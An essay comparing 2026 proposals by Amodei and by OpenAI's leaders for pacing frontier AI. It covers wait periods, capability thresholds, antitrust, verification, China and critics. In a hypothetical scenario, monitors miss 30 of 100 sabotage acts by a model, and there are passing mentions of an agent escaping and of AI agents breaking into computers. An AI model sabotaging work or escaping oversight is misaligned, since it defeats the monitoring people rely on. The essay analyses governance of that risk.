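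In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now puts the proposed speed at 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. He considers a case in which recursive self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six waits under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, although the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models.

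### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman's proposal, published the same day, would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin explains that developers could loosen the limit as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

In their post, OpenAI's leaders distinguish a commercial, a national and a human view of AI. In the commercial view, competition between companies gives people choice and prevents too much power from concentrating. In the national view, countries want strong systems for their security. Only the human view gives a developer a reason to stop at a particular level of ability, because in that view, people should keep control of their own future even if a more capable system would earn more money or win a war.

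The proposed thresholds are closer to OpenAI's principle of November 2025 than Amodei's speed limit is, because a developer cannot pass a threshold until it produces the required evidence. A wait ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has made the model safer. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

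However, Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is defensible, since a company shouldn't choose the limit for everyone, but society still needs an institution to make that decision.

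OpenAI had already said more about who might enforce such rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments, and called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. In September, Altman urged the UN Security Council to support shared standards. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, describes pacing as joint action by developers combined with government measures that change developers' incentives. In it, OpenAI promises concrete proposals soon. The November post gives a principle for the thresholds but does not yet specify the rest of the design.

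### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Act restricted | Evidence required | Verifier | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet | None |
| Amodei's September plan | Capabilities outpacing safety work | Advancing capabilities too fast | Adequate alignment and safeguards | Embedded evaluators | Depends on governments |
| Amodei's speed limit | A significantly more capable frontier model | Using it to improve the next model | None; 60 to 90 days have to pass | Embedded evaluators could check | Depends on the law |
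| Amodei's tests and thresholds | The start of training or internal use, or a capability threshold | Training or deployment | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Government or licensed third parties | An order blocking training or release |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A threshold of ability relative to people | Passing the threshold | Enough safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor | Not named | Not named |

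Suppose a company has the data and computers ready to train a large new model. In trials with a smaller version, the company's monitors missed 30 of 100 acts of sabotage, and its staff expect the full model to be harder to monitor.

The tools requested in the July letter don't exist yet, so the letter wouldn't affect this company. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would probably learn about the trials and could report them. Whether the company waited would depend on its own caution and on any limits it had agreed on with rivals.

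Amodei's proposed law would apply earlier, requiring the company to assess the risks before starting the run and allowing testers to block it. The speed limit alone would do much less. It would keep the company's newest model from helping with the work for two or three months, after which the company could go ahead with its monitors still missing 30 of every 100 acts.

Altman and Brockman's proposal seems designed for this case, since it requires the developer to show that people can monitor the model. But the full model doesn't exist yet, so the developer would have to predict its behaviour from the smaller one. The developer might also argue that the full model would stay below the first threshold, and nobody has said where that threshold is. Without a verifier, the developer would judge its own prediction.

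The two November proposals fit together fairly well. OpenAI's leaders describe a condition that would hold the model back until monitoring improved, and Amodei describes officials who could enforce it. A legislator could combine them by making a failed monitoring test one of the grounds for blocking a training run.

### Competition law

Developers might be sued if they agreed to such limits without a law requiring them. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Companies can usually agree on a technical safety standard, but an agreement to delay better products looks much more like a cartel. Customers could complain that they were paying for worse models because the sellers had agreed not to improve them.

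Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could distinguish their case by restricting only activities they had good evidence were dangerous, but they would still face considerable legal risk.

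Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also mentioned antitrust as a difficulty. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would help a little, with a narrow exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. Sharing how an agent escaped is very different from agreeing when to train the next one, so developers probably couldn't rely on this exemption for a joint slowdown.

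*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss training schedules could also discuss prices. Congress could avoid most of this problem by imposing the limits itself. If a law makes every frontier developer wait 90 days, the companies don't need to agree on anything. An exemption matters mainly if Congress doesn't act and the companies want to coordinate voluntarily.

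### Verification

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global slowdown, and said that all the leading developers would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Scientific American reports that Anthropic offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

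Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each superpower stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came through the gate. Like missile factories, large training runs are hard to hide, since they need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Internal use is much harder to see from outside, because a finished model designing its successor runs in the same kind of building, on the same chips, as one answering customers' questions.

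Amodei's wait would be fairly easy to check from a company's records if it covered all use of a new model. But Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety research, and it isn't clear what counts as safety research. For example, making a model more reliable at following instructions improves its alignment but also makes it a better researcher. Evaluators would have to judge the purpose of each project, unless lawmakers allowed only a short list of safety tasks during the wait.

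OpenAI's limits would need a different kind of check, because they depend on what a model can do and how well people can monitor it. An inspector would have to run the tests or watch the developer run them, which requires access to unreleased models. Companies already give this access to a few evaluators in their own countries, but they would be very reluctant to give it to inspectors from a rival country.

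### Developers outside an agreement

Limits on the leading developers would help those who hadn't accepted them catch up. Some would be startups, and others would publish model weights that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI doesn't want frontier rules to become a policy against open models. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign an open letter supporting open weights, published shortly before the July letter, but said it had never advocated banning open weights.

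A rule based on capability works reasonably well for open models while they trail the most capable closed ones. It becomes much stricter once an open model reaches a capability threshold, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The developer would have to provide evidence that the model is safe before publishing its weights.

Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Such a crackdown would matter under any shared limit, because outsiders who could cheaply copy much of a leader's progress would gain from the leader's research without accepting the same restrictions.

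### China and the 2026 talks

The most important outsiders are in China. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers never slowed, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

Amodei proposes negotiating with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. American negotiators could offer to ease the restrictions, but the restrictions also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that a shared limit is meant to keep China behind. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes Amodei on both China and open models. Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't settle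 whether export controls work.

The governments' talks have produced less than either November proposal would need. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't limit what either country trains, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, for example, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

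People who want an agreement disagree about how many countries it needs. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks the US and China would be enough to begin with. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for a UN process that gives a central role to the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and for an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact on human control, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed. Ball's approach would probably be faster, because only two governments would have to agree, and they host most of the leading developers. Countries left out would still share the risk, so they have a fair claim to a say in the rules later.

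### Objections to the proposals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), meaning that large companies are asking for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. Sacks argues that a company with a single family of models can spread the cost of testing and auditing, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

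The plan applies only to developers at or near the frontier, so most of those custom models would be exempt. OpenAI's Lehane likewise wants to limit the requirements to a few well-resourced laboratories. VandeHei and Allen instead reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models because people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate small models, so it conflicts with the first reply, which exempts them.

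Sacks's objection is stronger for a company about to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The government could reduce this problem without weakening safety standards by paying for the tests or by charging each developer according to its revenue.

Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, objects to who is writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they hindered it. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public.

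Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much, their pay will come from the same investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

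Amodei's November outline addresses part of this by letting officials block training and releases. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Lawmakers could deal with the pay problem by copying the federal agency that supervises national banks, which charges the banks fees and pays its own examiners, so no examiner's salary depends on pleasing a particular bank. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year or two after evaluating it would also help. But Karpf's objection to letting companies design their own regulation still applies to a bill that closely follows an essay by one of their chief executives.

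Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, similarly objects that the public is absent from these decisions. Altman had argued that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. These results are evidence that voters would accept stricter rules than Congress has passed, though polls can't determine where to set a capability threshold. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new federal laws on AI.

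Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's outline. He agrees that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with that law. He mainly objects to Amodei's belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Anthropic has long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that its own practices, the "top" of this race, are "still woefully inadequate".

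Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says a leading company has more influence over the others. A shared limit set by law would weaken this argument for staying ahead, because it would force rivals to adopt better practices even if Anthropic weren't the leader. It wouldn't address Mowshowitz's point about the standard itself, because if today's best practices are inadequate for superintelligence, a law requiring every company to follow them would still let all of them go too far.
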